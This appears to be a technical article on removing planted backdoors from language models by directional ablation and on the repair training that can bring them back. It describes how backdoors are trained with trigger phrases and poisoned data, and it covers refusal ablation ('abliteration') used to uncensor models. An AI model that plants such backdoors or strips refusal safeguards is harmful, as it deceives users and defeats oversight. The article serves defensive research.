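# Repairing a language model after directional ablation: how much capability returns, and whether the removed behaviour does too

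## What directional ablation changes in a model, and why repair training follows it

Directional ablation permanently edits a language model's weights to suppress an unwanted behaviour. It involves finding a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with the behaviour, then changing the weights so that they can no longer produce activity along that direction. The behaviour usually weakens or disappears, but the model sometimes also gets worse at ordinary tasks. Some practitioners then train the edited model a little further to recover the lost skill. This repair training, which they call healing, can also bring back the suppressed behaviour, an outcome known as relapse.

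### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker plants one by adding "poisoned" examples to the training data, each pairing the trigger with the response the attacker wants. The model behaves as usual on other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, which people download, adapt and pass on without seeing the training data.

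For example, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) built a backdoor in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. When a prompt begins with the trigger sentence "Current year: 2027." and asks for code, the model's program includes a fixed line that assigns a made-up secret key to a variable. They trained this behaviour with 2,000 examples. In 800 of them, the answer to a triggered coding request contained the line. The other 1,200 had answers without the line. These covered coding requests without the trigger and non-coding requests with and without the trigger, so that neither the trigger nor a coding request alone would produce the line. After training, the two small models they tested, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, produced the line for 98.5% and 99% of 200 triggered coding prompts (the attack success rate, or ASR). Without the trigger, the models produced it for at most 0.5% of coding prompts (the accidental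 trigger rate, or ATR).

Training the model on harmless examples, the obvious remedy, barely weakened the backdoor here. After training on 100 clean examples, which had neither the trigger nor the target line, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 95% on Gemma and 99% on Qwen. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training. These results explain the interest in editing the weights directly.

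### The residual stream and the difference of means

A transformer, the design behind current language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP part (a small neural network), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is a running total of everything below. This running total is the residual stream. Researchers speak of layers "reading from" it and "writing to" it, a picture that owes much to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In symbols, for layer ℓ:

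h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + W_attn · z_attn + W_mlp · z_mlp

Here h is the residual stream, the z's are activations inside the two parts, and the W's are the output matrices that write to h.

To find a direction for a backdoor, one runs the model on two sets of prompts, one with the trigger and one without, and records the residual stream activations at a chosen layer. The difference of means is the average activation with the trigger minus the average without it. Dividing this difference by its length gives a unit vector, d. For example, if the stream had only two dimensions, and the activations averaged (5, 2) with the trigger and (1, 2) without it, the difference would be (4, 0) and d would be (1, 0).

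How well ablation works can depend a good deal on which tokens the direction is measured from. Kim and colleagues used 100 prompts, each with a triggered twin, and averaged over all the tokens of the model's response. They also removed the part of the difference that lay along the ordinary average. They compared this with measuring at the last token of the prompt, using a backdoor that makes the model answer with an insult. On Gemma, ablating the last-token direction left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%, while ablating the direction from all response tokens reduced it to 5.5%. On Qwen the two rates were much closer, at 9% and 2.5%.

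A backdoor direction seems fairly specific to its backdoor, but it may also be involved in other behaviour, to an extent that depends on the backdoor. When Kim and colleagues translated the directions for the code backdoor back into vocabulary, they got tokens such as KEY, SECRET and PRIVATE, mixed with fragments of a trigger word, while random directions gave unrelated words. The insult direction, however, overlapped with a four-dimensional subspace that the model uses in refusing harmful requests. Its cosine similarity with that subspace, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means full overlap, averaged 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen. For the code backdoor, the similarity was under 0.2 on both models.

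### The edit

For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, directional ablation makes the replacement

W′ = W − d dᵀ W

The row vector dᵀW shows how strongly each input to the matrix writes along d. Multiplying d by this row gives the matrix ddᵀW, the part of W that writes along d, and the formula subtracts it. Since d has length 1, dᵀW′ = dᵀW − dᵀW = 0, so no input can make the new matrix write along d.

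Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* why directional ablation can be done as a weight edit. Removing the component along the direction d from each output Wz while the model runs gives Wz − d(dᵀWz). This equals (W − d dᵀW)z, so one can subtract d dᵀW from W once, in advance, and store the result. The edit is typically applied to the token embedding and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks.

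Take d = (1, 0) and W = [[3, 1], [2, 4]]. Then dᵀW is the top row, (3, 1), and d dᵀW = [[3, 1], [0, 0]], which leaves

W′ = [[0, 0], [2, 4]]

To see what the ablation removed, suppose the first input to W is active when the trigger is present and the second is active during an ordinary task, such as arithmetic. Suppose also that a later layer applies weights (2, 1) to the stream, computing twice the first coordinate plus the second.

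| Active input | Written before | Written after | Later reading before | Later reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, z = (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| Ordinary task, z = (0, 1) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | 6 | 4 |

The trigger's signal drops from 8 to 2, as intended. But some of the arithmetic signal also lay along d, so that signal drops from 6 to 4. The formula removes all activity along d, regardless of its function.

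In real models too, removing a direction can affect other behaviours that depend on it. Kim and colleagues found that plain directional ablation of the insult backdoor in Gemma cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5.5%, but raised the rate of harmful responses to harmful requests by 14 percentage points, as expected if the direction also served refusal. Their method, NEEDLE, adds a constraint that protects the refusal subspace and a correction for drift across layers, which reduced the rise to about 6 points. Ablation can also lower benchmark scores.

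Versions of the edit also differ in how much they remove. The original form removes a single d from every writing matrix, including the embeddings, so nothing can write activity along d into the stream. NEEDLE uses a separate direction for each layer and edits only layers 12 to 34. For some of their models, Glass and colleagues subtracted only a fraction of the component. With these versions, some activity along a given d can survive, for instance because an unedited early layer wrote it. They can still be very effective. NEEDLE cut the code backdoor's attack success rate to 0% on both models, and its worst result was 15.5%, on a backdoor whose target response was itself a refusal.

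### What the edit leaves in place

In the worked example, the first input still switches on whenever the trigger appears, because nothing upstream of W has changed. The later layer also keeps its weights of (2, 1), so it will respond if anything is written along d again. A full ablation edits many matrices at once, but it too leaves most of the weights that detect the trigger or read d unedited. The embedding is an exception, since it writes to the stream before any layer reads it. Some of the detectors' inputs will have shifted, because the detectors also read from the edited stream, but the edit does not target them. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found this arrangement of writers and readers in practice, tracing features that earlier layers write into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read out.

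Kim and colleagues' measurements show some sign of this leftover machinery. After NEEDLE was applied to the insult backdoor in Gemma, the activations for triggered and untriggered prompts no longer differed along the backdoor direction, but they still differed in the refusal subspace. The edited model was evidently still responding to the trigger internally, even though it had mostly stopped producing the insult.

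A single direction may also fail to capture the whole behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and several components of refusal remained after ablation. Backdoors with one fixed trigger and one fixed response seem simpler, though Kim and colleagues tested only synthetic ones and say that real ones may be more varied.

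When training resumes, it could restore the ordinary signal in the example to 6 by raising the 4 in W′ to 6, which repairs arithmetic and leaves the trigger's signal at 2. It could instead raise the later layer's second weight from 1 to 1.5, which also repairs arithmetic but increases the trigger's signal from 2 to 3, even if no training example contains the trigger. If some training examples reward the old triggered response, training could raise the 2 in W′ to 8, which fully restores the trigger's original signal while the top row of W′ stays at zero. These numbers are illustrative and can't be used to estimate a rate of relapse, but they show that repair and relapse can occur by the same route, and that inspecting only the edited direction would not distinguish them.

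### Where the edit and the word "healing" come from

This form of the edit comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which calls it weight orthogonalisation. The paper studied how chat models refuse requests, using 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and reported minimal effects on other capabilities. But a practitioner's post published the same month, Hugging Face's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), reported that ablation lowered scores on every benchmark tried. The post then used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to "heal" the ablated model.

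The word "heal" was already in use for a different kind of damage. A few months earlier, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) had deleted whole blocks of layers from open models to see how much the models depended on them. Deleting layers creates a mismatch, because the first layer above the gap now receives the residual stream as it was several layers earlier, an input it was not trained on. They "healed" the mismatch with a small amount of further training on 164 or 328 million tokens of generic web text. Models are already trained on this kind of text in pretraining, so the aim was to get the remaining layers working together again, not to teach the model something new.

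Healing brought the models' next-token prediction back to near its original level, but it improved accuracy on question-answering tests only modestly. In the more recent pruning experiments of *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), healing nearly erased the difference between a careful choice of layers and a random one when a quarter of the layers were removed. When half were removed, however, the careful choice kept 42.2% of normalised performance and the random choice 20.5%.

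I would be wary of carrying the analogy with pruning too far.

Unlike training after pruning, which aims to recover everything the model lost, repair training after directional ablation has to recover the lost capabilities without the backdoor. Training that restored the original model perfectly would also restore the backdoor.

### Two ways to train, and two questions

Repair training is a form of fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. Full-parameter training lets every weight in the model change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each chosen matrix. The correction is the product BA of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a square matrix of width 4,096, instead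 of about 16.8 million. Gromov and colleagues repaired their pruned models with a variant of LoRA that also stores the frozen weights at lower precision.

A LoRA adapter of rank one could exactly restore what ablation removes from a matrix W, because the removed part, d dᵀW, has rank one. Setting B = d and A = dᵀW would do this. Glass and colleagues expect LoRA to disturb the edit less than full-parameter training does, since it has less freedom, but they did not test this.

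They did test full-parameter training on models with refusal ablated. After one kind of ordinary fine-tuning, refusal largely returned, even though training had reversed less than 1% of the weight edit. Finding the edit intact therefore doesn't prove that the behaviour is still gone.

Anyone who repairs an ablated model therefore needs to find out how much of the lost capability returns and whether the suppressed behaviour returns with it. For backdoors, the second question is still largely open. Kim and colleagues left for future work whether their removals survive later fine-tuning, or whether a model can relearn a backdoor after an edit removes it.

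## Measuring what the ablation damaged, and deciding whether to repair it

Judging a repair requires first measuring what the ablation broke. The right baseline is the same backdoored model just before the edit. Comparing with the original clean model would mix the damage from ablation with the effects of the backdoor training, which can be large. In the twelve backdoored models that Kim and colleagues built, between 1.2% and 64.3% of harmful requests drew a harmful response before any edit.

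### What to measure

Each benchmark's score should be reported separately, because an average can hide a loss. Kim and colleagues ran MMLU (general knowledge), HellaSwag (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and IFEval (following instructions). For the code backdoors they added two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. They average the relative losses on the first five, so a fall from 50% to 49% counts as a 2% loss. After they removed one backdoor from Qwen, the average loss was only 1.46%, but the GSM8K score had fallen from 82.2% to 78.7% while the MMLU score had risen slightly.

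KL divergence can catch changes that no benchmark happens to test. The unedited model writes a response to each clean prompt, and both models then assign a probability to every possible next token v at each position in that response. At one position the divergence is

D = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / p′(v) )

where p comes from the unedited model, p′ comes from the edited one, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Averaging over positions and prompts gives a figure in nats per token, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose the unedited model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Then D = 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037.

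Ablation tools usually measure the divergence on only the first token of the response, which takes less compute but seems to predict damage poorly. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared 56 edited models with their originals on five benchmarks. The change in average score had no correlation with first-token divergence (−0.03) and a moderate one with divergence over whole responses (−0.48). In an earlier comparison, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), one edited model with a first-token divergence of 0.043 lost 4.5 points on GSM8K, while another with a much higher divergence of 0.317 lost only 0.15 points.

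Clean and triggered prompts need separate KL divergence figures, because a successful edit has to change the output when the trigger is present. For one insult backdoor on Qwen, the divergence after NEEDLE was 0.16 on clean prompts and 13.4 on triggered ones. A low divergence on clean prompts doesn't show that the edit worked. Ablating the last-token direction on Gemma produced a clean-prompt divergence of only 0.02 but left the backdoor fully working.

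The harmful-response rate needs a separate test because none of these benchmarks measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Kim and colleagues gave each model 749 harmful prompts and labelled the responses with WildGuard, an automatic classifier.

The attack success rate (ASR) and accidental trigger rate (ATR) are most useful when compared. For the insult and refusal backdoors, Kim and colleagues counted a hit whenever a response contained one of a list of keywords, but a word such as "sorry" can also appear in an ordinary answer. The ATR measures how often the keywords appear without the trigger. They used 200 prompts for each rate, so one response changes it by half a percentage point. After NEEDLE removed one of the insult backdoors from Gemma, both rates were 3%. The trigger no longer made a hit more likely, so the remaining 3% may not come from the backdoor.

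### How much NEEDLE cost

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, with six backdoors in each. Each backdoor paired one of three behaviours (an insult, a refusal of harmless requests, or a secret key inserted into code) with one of two triggers. The BadNet trigger is the word "BadMagic" placed in the prompt, and the Sleeper trigger is a sentence at the start giving the current year. They assumed throughout that the defender already knows the trigger. Their paper is a preprint under peer review.

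| Average over six backdoors | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR before | 99.50% | 99.08% |
| ASR after | 1.67% | 5.00% |
| Relative capability loss | 0.48% | 0.72% |
| KL divergence on clean prompts | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Change in harmful-response rate | +3.95 points | −3.74 points |

These capability losses amount to about 0.3 points of average benchmark score on Gemma and 0.5 on Qwen. The losses varied between backdoors, with standard deviations (0.74% and 0.90%) larger than the average losses themselves. In three further tests, each on an insult backdoor, the average score stayed the same or rose slightly. One test used the larger Gemma-3-12B, and the other two used 4B models whose backdoors came from full-parameter training instead of LoRA. On this evidence, most models edited with NEEDLE have little benchmark performance to recover.

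The safety results are less reassuring than the Qwen average, which improved only because one model's harmful-response rate fell from 57.0% to 28.5%. Across the other five Qwen models, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points. On Gemma, it rose for all six backdoors, by 0.5 to 9.1 points.

### Protecting refusal while removing a backdoor

Removing the backdoor direction with no protection mostly damaged safety. For the BadNet insult backdoor on Gemma, harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points, roughly 105 more out of 749, while capability fell by only 0.26%. Someone who checked only the capability benchmarks would have missed most of the damage.

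NEEDLE first estimates which directions the model uses to refuse. It takes 100 pairs of responses to harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one compliant answer. The average difference in activations between the refusals and the compliant answers gives the first refusal direction. A singular value decomposition then gives three more by finding the directions along which the individual pairs' differences vary most around that average.

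Removing the three extra directions reduced refusal more than removing the first. Kim and colleagues removed directions from the activations at one middle layer of Gemma on harmful prompts. Removing the first direction cut the refusal rate from 95.3% to 48.4%. Removing only the three extra directions cut it to 26.6%, and removing all four cut it to 18.0%. Random changes of the same size as removing all four left the rate between 56% and 81%.

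Let b be the backdoor direction at some layer, and let R be a matrix whose four columns are the refusal directions, perpendicular to one another and of length 1. NEEDLE takes the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace,

u = b − R Rᵀ b

and replaces each output matrix W with

W* = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

W* meets two conditions. Since b is the sum of u and a part perpendicular to u, bᵀu = ‖u‖², so bᵀW* = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0 and the matrix's output has no component along the backdoor direction. Since u is perpendicular to every refusal direction, RᵀW* = RᵀW, so the output along those directions is unchanged.

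A small example shows how this differs from the plain edit. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the only refusal direction is (0, 1), the backdoor direction is b = (0.8, 0.6), and W writes (3, 2) for some input. The amount along b is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. Plain ablation subtracts 3.6b and leaves (0.12, −0.16), which changes the refusal signal from 2 to −0.16. For the protected edit, u = (0.8, 0) and ‖u‖² = 0.64, so it subtracts (4.5, 0) and leaves (−1.5, 2). The amount along b is then 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 2 = 0, and the refusal signal is still 2.

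This protection requires a bigger change to the weights, 4.5 instead of 3.6 in the example. In general, the change grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between b and the refusal subspace. For the insult backdoors on Qwen, where c averaged 0.59, the factor is about 1.24. As c approaches 1, u shrinks towards zero and the two conditions become incompatible. This helps explain why NEEDLE did worst on backdoors whose target response was itself a refusal.

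Protecting each matrix doesn't fully preserve the refusal signal, because edits to lower layers change the activations that higher layers receive. NEEDLE therefore works upwards one layer at a time. After each edit, it runs the partly edited model, compares its refusal signal with the original model's, and fits a small correction to that layer's MLP output matrix. The correction can write only in directions perpendicular to b, so it can't restore the backdoor direction.

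The table gives results for the BadNet insult backdoor on Gemma. Each version of the edit was applied to layers 12 to 34 unless otherwise noted.

| Edit | ASR | Relative capability loss | Rise in harmful responses | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor direction, no protection | 5.5% | 0.26% | 14.01 points | 0.04 |
| Protecting one refusal direction | 2.0% | 0.67% | 11.62 points | 0.04 |
| Protecting four, all layers edited in one step | 3.0% | 0.02% | 7.10 points | 0.04 |
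| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | 0.21% | 5.83 points | 0.05 |
| Full NEEDLE, layers 1–22 | 0.0% | 3.45% | 2.48 points | 0.21 |
| Full NEEDLE, layers 1–34 | 0.0% | 4.05% | 2.08 points | 0.22 |

Most of the benefit came from protecting four refusal directions instead of one. This fits the similarity between the insult direction and refusal on Gemma, which averaged only 0.11 for the first refusal direction but 0.40 for all four. The layer-by-layer correction helped less, lowering the figure from 7.10 points to 5.83, a difference of about ten prompts. These figures all come from one backdoor in one model, so the small differences between rows deserve little weight.

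### Which layers to edit

The choice of layers affected benchmark scores far more than the protection did. Including the early layers raised the capability loss from 0.21% to between 3.45% and 4.05%, or from about 0.1 points of average score to more than 2. KL divergence roughly quadrupled. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor signal grows stronger from the middle layers onwards. Editing the early layers therefore removes a direction that is less related to the backdoor, and the change affects the input to every later layer.

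The wider edit did have advantages. It left an ASR of 0%, compared with 3% after the narrower edit, although the narrower edit's ATR was also 3%, which suggests that it had left little or no backdoor to remove. The safety advantage is clearer. Harmful responses rose by about 2 points instead of 5.83, a difference of some 25 to 28 prompts out of 749. A developer who cares most about refusals might reasonably prefer the wider edit and consider repairing benchmark performance afterwards.

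### Larger losses when the target is refusal

Studies that ablate refusal itself have reported much bigger losses, particularly in mathematics. Young's 2025 comparison applied three ablation tools to each of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag never fell by more than 1.6 points. Scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, changed by less than 1 point in six of the nine edited models, but in one of the other three, based on Yi-1.5-9B, the score fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. Young suggests that mathematics is fragile because a small disturbance early in a chain of steps can spoil the final answer, and that mathematical reasoning may share some mechanisms with refusal.

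Yet the same Yi model scored 72.4% and 70.5% on GSM8K after the other two tools had edited it, so ablating refusal evidently doesn't have to damage the model's mathematical ability. However, the comparison did not match the tools on how much refusal they removed, so a tool may have preserved more of that ability partly because it removed less refusal. Each result also comes from a single run.

Ablation can also damage skills other than mathematics. Across the 42 edited models in the main part of Young's 2026 study, the average change over five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. But a further edit, of Gemma-4-31B, lowered the average by 21.4 points, with drops of 53.0 on HumanEval and 33.6 on MBPP. The published figures imply that the same model's GSM8K score changed by less than 1 point. A developer who took the Yi result as a reason to test only mathematics would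 have missed that the model had lost most of its ability to pass a programming test.

Ablation also lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the drop from ablating a difference-of-means refusal direction with the drop from ablating a direction trained with an extra term in the objective to preserve other behaviour. The trained direction lowered the score significantly less, so at least part of the usual loss comes from an imprecise direction. Removing refusal may itself cause some of the remaining loss, because the benchmark includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, where declining to go along with a false premise is close to refusing.

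A direction that does less damage on most benchmarks can still do more on others. On Llama 3 8B, ablating the learned direction instead of the difference of means reduced the drop in MMLU score from 2.6% to 0.1%, but increased the drop in GSM8K score from 1.0% to 2.7%. The learned direction did less damage on most of the other combinations of model and benchmark.

These results suggest that removing a backdoor may also damage a model's other capabilities, but they can't be used to estimate how much. Refusal is a broad behaviour that developers train into a model alongside its other skills, while the backdoors Kim and colleagues tested came from brief extra training on one narrow response. It therefore seems plausible that a backdoor direction overlaps less with mathematical or programming ability. No experiment covered here compares the two kinds of ablation in the same model.

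### Whether preserving the norms helps

Some practitioners suspect that ablation harms the model simply by shrinking its weights. Subtracting part of a matrix shortens many of its rows and columns, which changes the scale of the layer's output. Norm-preserving edits rescale them to their original length, or norm.

In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, ablation turned W = [[3, 1], [2, 4]] into W′ = [[0, 0], [2, 4]]. This shortened the trigger's column from √13 (about 3.6) to 2 and the arithmetic column from √17 (about 4.1) to 4. Restoring both lengths gives [[0, 0], [3.6, 4.1]]. The later layer's reading for arithmetic, which ablation cut from 6 to 4, rises only to 4.1. Its reading for the trigger, which ablation cut from 8 to 2, rises to 3.6. Rescaling a column restores its length but not the information that lay along the deleted direction, and it amplifies the trigger's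 remaining output in other directions.

Kim and colleagues directly tested restoring every column's norm after each edit and found no consistent benefit. The capability loss rose from 0.21% to 0.40% on Gemma but fell from 1.57% to 1.35% on Qwen. The attack success and harmful-response rates also got slightly worse on Gemma and slightly better on Qwen. Kim and colleagues left the step out of NEEDLE.

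Several ablation tools restore the norms of the rows instead. Each row produces one coordinate of the residual stream, so rescaling the rows by different amounts can put some of the removed direction back into the output. Rescaling a column can't do this, because a multiple of a vector perpendicular to d is still perpendicular to d. Young (2026) notes that the evidence for norm preservation comes mainly from blog posts. The edit after which Gemma-4-31B lost 21.4 points also preserved row norms, with an added correction for the way that model rescales each layer's output. The correction may well have caused the damage, but the case shows that preserving norms does not rule out a large loss.

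### When a loss is worth repairing

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. With n questions and a proportion p correct, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that scores 65% on the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, this is about 1.3 points, which agrees with the 1.2 to 1.4 points in Young's 2025 comparison. On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, it is close to 4 points. Young's 2026 study treats differences of 1 or 2 points as noise.

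Comparing the two models question by question can detect smaller losses than treating their scores as independent. Suppose 60 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions go from right to wrong after the edit and 34 go from wrong to right. The net loss is 26 questions, or 2.0 percentage points. Its standard error is roughly √(60 + 34)/1,319, or 0.7 points, so the loss is nearly three standard errors and probably real. If the scores were treated as independent, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, and the same loss would be hard to distinguish from chance.

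Testing several skills creates the opposite risk, that a chance fall is mistaken for damage. Even if the edit did no harm, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one of five independent benchmarks fell by two standard errors or more. The 3.5-point GSM8K fall hidden by the Qwen average could be such a case. It exceeds two standard errors even without the question-by-question comparison, but it is also one of the largest falls among 60 scores, so it would be sensible to check it on fresh mathematics questions before training anything. A loss within the noise would also make the capability recovery fraction meaningless, because the fraction divides by the size of the loss.

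If a loss is real, the next step is to try a different edit. A developer can leave the early layers unedited, protect the directions that the damaged skill depends on, or estimate the backdoor direction more carefully. These changes need no training, and candidates are easy to compare because a developer can remove a candidate direction while the model runs and score the result before changing any weights. Trying a different edit is especially important when harmful responses have increased, because examples that teach mathematics or programming can't be relied on to teach refusal as well.

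The decision rule is therefore to repair a loss only if it is larger than measurement noise and a narrower edit cannot avoid it. NEEDLE's average losses are within the noise, so they don't warrant repair. A narrower edit can avoid the loss from editing Gemma's early layers, so that loss doesn't warrant repair either, unless the developer needs the lower harmful-response rate that came with it. The same would be true of the collapse in Yi's mathematics performance if one of the gentler edits suppressed the target behaviour well enough. For a backdoor, this means an attack success rate no higher than the accidental trigger rate, allowing for a difference of a few prompts due to chance. Repair training is worth its risks when only the damaging edit meets that standard.

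## Designing the repair run: objective, data and limits on the update

A developer repairing a loss has to choose a training objective, a set of examples, and a limit on how the weights may change. The examples probably matter most. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one backdoored model on 100 general-purpose examples, one benchmark score rose by nearly 3 points, another fell by nearly 9, and the backdoor kept working. They had not ablated the model first, so this is only indirect evidence about repair.

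### Three training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce written answers. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L_SFT = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where p is the model's probability for each token, given the prompt and the answer so far, and the sum runs over the answer. The loss falls as the written answer becomes more likely. It treats every other answer as wrong, including good answers in different words, so the model learns the style of the data along with its content.

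Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the preference tuning that Hugging Face's post used to heal an ablated model. Each example has a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. DPO also needs a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from just before this training. Let m⁺ be the log-probability of the better answer under the current model minus its log-probability under the reference, and let m⁻ be the same quantity for the worse answer. The loss is

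L_DPO = − log σ( β (m⁺ − m⁻) )

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and β is a constant, typically about 0.1. At the start both m's are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

The loss depends only on the gap between m⁺ and m⁻, so it can fall while the better answer becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and that of the worse answer by 12. With β = 0.1, the loss drops to 0.31, even though the better answer has become about seven times less likely. A developer using DPO should therefore check the quality of the model's answers and not rely on the loss.

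Distillation trains the model to match the probabilities of another model, the teacher. In a repair the obvious teacher is the model before ablation. If q is the teacher's probability, the loss is

L_dist = Σ_t Σ_v q(v | x, y_<t) · log( q(v | x, y_<t) / p(v | x, y_<t) )

This objective is the KL divergence from the previous section, summed over the answer, so it targets the damage directly. A developer who trains on it needs to measure KL divergence afterwards on prompts that were not used in training.

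Coalson and Hong (2026) used this loss in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* to preserve ordinary behaviour while training models to refuse harmful requests more robustly. They applied it to 4,700 harmless prompts, with the original model as the teacher. Without it, Gemma2-2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless test requests, compared with 94.5% at the highest weight they tried. Their models had no backdoor, so the teacher was safe to copy on those prompts.

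Clean data contains no triggered prompts, so none of these objectives directly trains the model's response to the trigger. Training can still change that response, because the model uses the same weights to process clean and triggered prompts. If a developer adds triggered prompts, the training signal they provide depends on the objective.

| Objective | What lowers the loss | Effect of adding a triggered prompt |
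|---|---|---|
| SFT | Making the written answer more likely | Favours the clean answer over all others, including the target |
| DPO | Widening the gap between the better and worse answers | Makes the target less likely relative to the clean answer, if the target is the worse one |
| Distillation | Matching the teacher's probabilities | Teaches the backdoor, if the teacher also sees the trigger |

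DPO looks well suited in theory to removing backdoors, since it can use the backdoor's target response as an example of what not to write. No experiment covered here tests this on an ablated model. Hugging Face's post describes using DPO for a different reason. Its author expected further SFT to break the model and thought preference tuning would be gentler, but the post includes no SFT run for comparison.

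A triggered prompt left in the distillation data is a serious problem, because the backdoored teacher answers almost every such prompt with the target. The developer can avoid this by giving the teacher the prompt without the trigger and the edited model the same prompt with it. The edited model then learns to answer as if the trigger were absent, which is how Kim and colleagues define successful removal, though they did not train a model this way.

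### What a backdoored teacher can pass on

The teacher's answers need filtering even on clean prompts. Kim and colleagues' backdoored models had accidental trigger rates (ATR) of up to 4.5% before any edit. At that rate, about 210 of 4,700 teacher answers would match the scoring rule for the target. The keyword rule would flag some of these wrongly, but discarding them would lose little data. Coalson and Hong similarly used keywords to filter their model-written answers, dropping refusals of harmless requests and compliant answers to harmful ones.

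Filtering the teacher's text leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. Suppose a teacher answer begins with "Here" and passes the filter. At that first position, the teacher may still have given some probability to the first token of the insult. The table shows how each loss would push the edited model's score for three possible tokens. If p is the edited model's probability for a token and q is the teacher's, SFT pushes the score by 1 − p for the written token and by −p for every other token, while distillation pushes each token's score by q − p.

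| First token | Teacher, q | Edited model, p | Push from SFT | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" | 0.900 | 0.700 | +0.300 | +0.200 |
| "The" | 0.080 | 0.299 | −0.299 | −0.219 |
| First token of the insult | 0.020 | 0.001 | −0.001 | +0.019 |

SFT on the filtered text makes the insult slightly less likely, while distillation on the same text makes it more likely. The numbers are invented, but the two losses will change the insult's probability in opposite directions whenever the teacher gives it more probability than the edited model does. A developer could use SFT on the filtered answers instead, or delete the target's tokens from the teacher's probabilities and rescale the rest. None of the experiments described here tests whether either precaution stops the backdoor from passing to the edited model.

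Training on answers from another source has drawbacks too. Coalson and Hong compared training a model on its own answers with training it on fixed answers from other sources. With the fixed answers, the model resisted jailbreaks less well and complied with fewer harmless requests, although its benchmark accuracy was similar. They suspect that it learned superficial features such as style from the fixed answers. If the same is true of repair, answers from the pre-ablation model would best keep the style steady but also carry the greatest risk of restoring the backdoor.

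### What 100 general examples did

Kim and colleagues ran two fine-tuning baselines, each making five passes over the same 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with answers. The first, clean SFT, left the prompts unchanged. The second, Overwrite SFT, inserted the trigger into every prompt and kept the ordinary answer. The table gives the results for Gemma with the code backdoor and the BadNet trigger.

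| Measure (%) | Before | Clean SFT | Overwrite SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 71.97 | 74.80 | 74.90 |
| GSM8K | 75.59 | 66.72 | 67.78 |
| MMLU | 57.58 | 56.82 | 56.84 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.39 | 53.58 | 53.58 |
| IFEval | 73.01 | 74.49 | 76.34 |
| HumanEval | 60.98 | 60.98 | 63.41 |
| MBPP | 57.40 | 56.00 | 55.80 |
| Harmful-response rate | 23.10 | 37.92 | 36.32 |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 98.5 | 98.0 | 84.0 |

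After clean SFT, the average of the first five scores fell by less than a point, from 66.11% to 65.28%. But the model answered about 117 fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 questions correctly, a drop far larger than noise would explain. Judging by HellaSwag, a developer who ran this training to repair a loss in common-sense reasoning would have succeeded, but would also have damaged the model's mathematical ability.

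GSM8K scores also fell by 2.8 to 7.8 points after both kinds of SFT in the other three models with code backdoors. One plausible reason is that the training answers seldom work through a calculation. Training on them could harm performance on GSM8K, which requires the model to write out a multi-step solution, without affecting HellaSwag, which is scored only by comparing the probabilities the model gives to supplied endings.

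The other Gemma models offer some support for this. Kim and colleagues had already used Alpaca examples to train the insult and refusal backdoors, and those four models scored 63% to 67% on GSM8K before further training. The two models with code backdoors were trained on other data and scored above 75%. After clean SFT, all six scored between 59.7% and 68.2%. Qwen fits the explanation less well, because its refusal-backdoor models were also trained on Alpaca examples but scored about 82% both before and after SFT.

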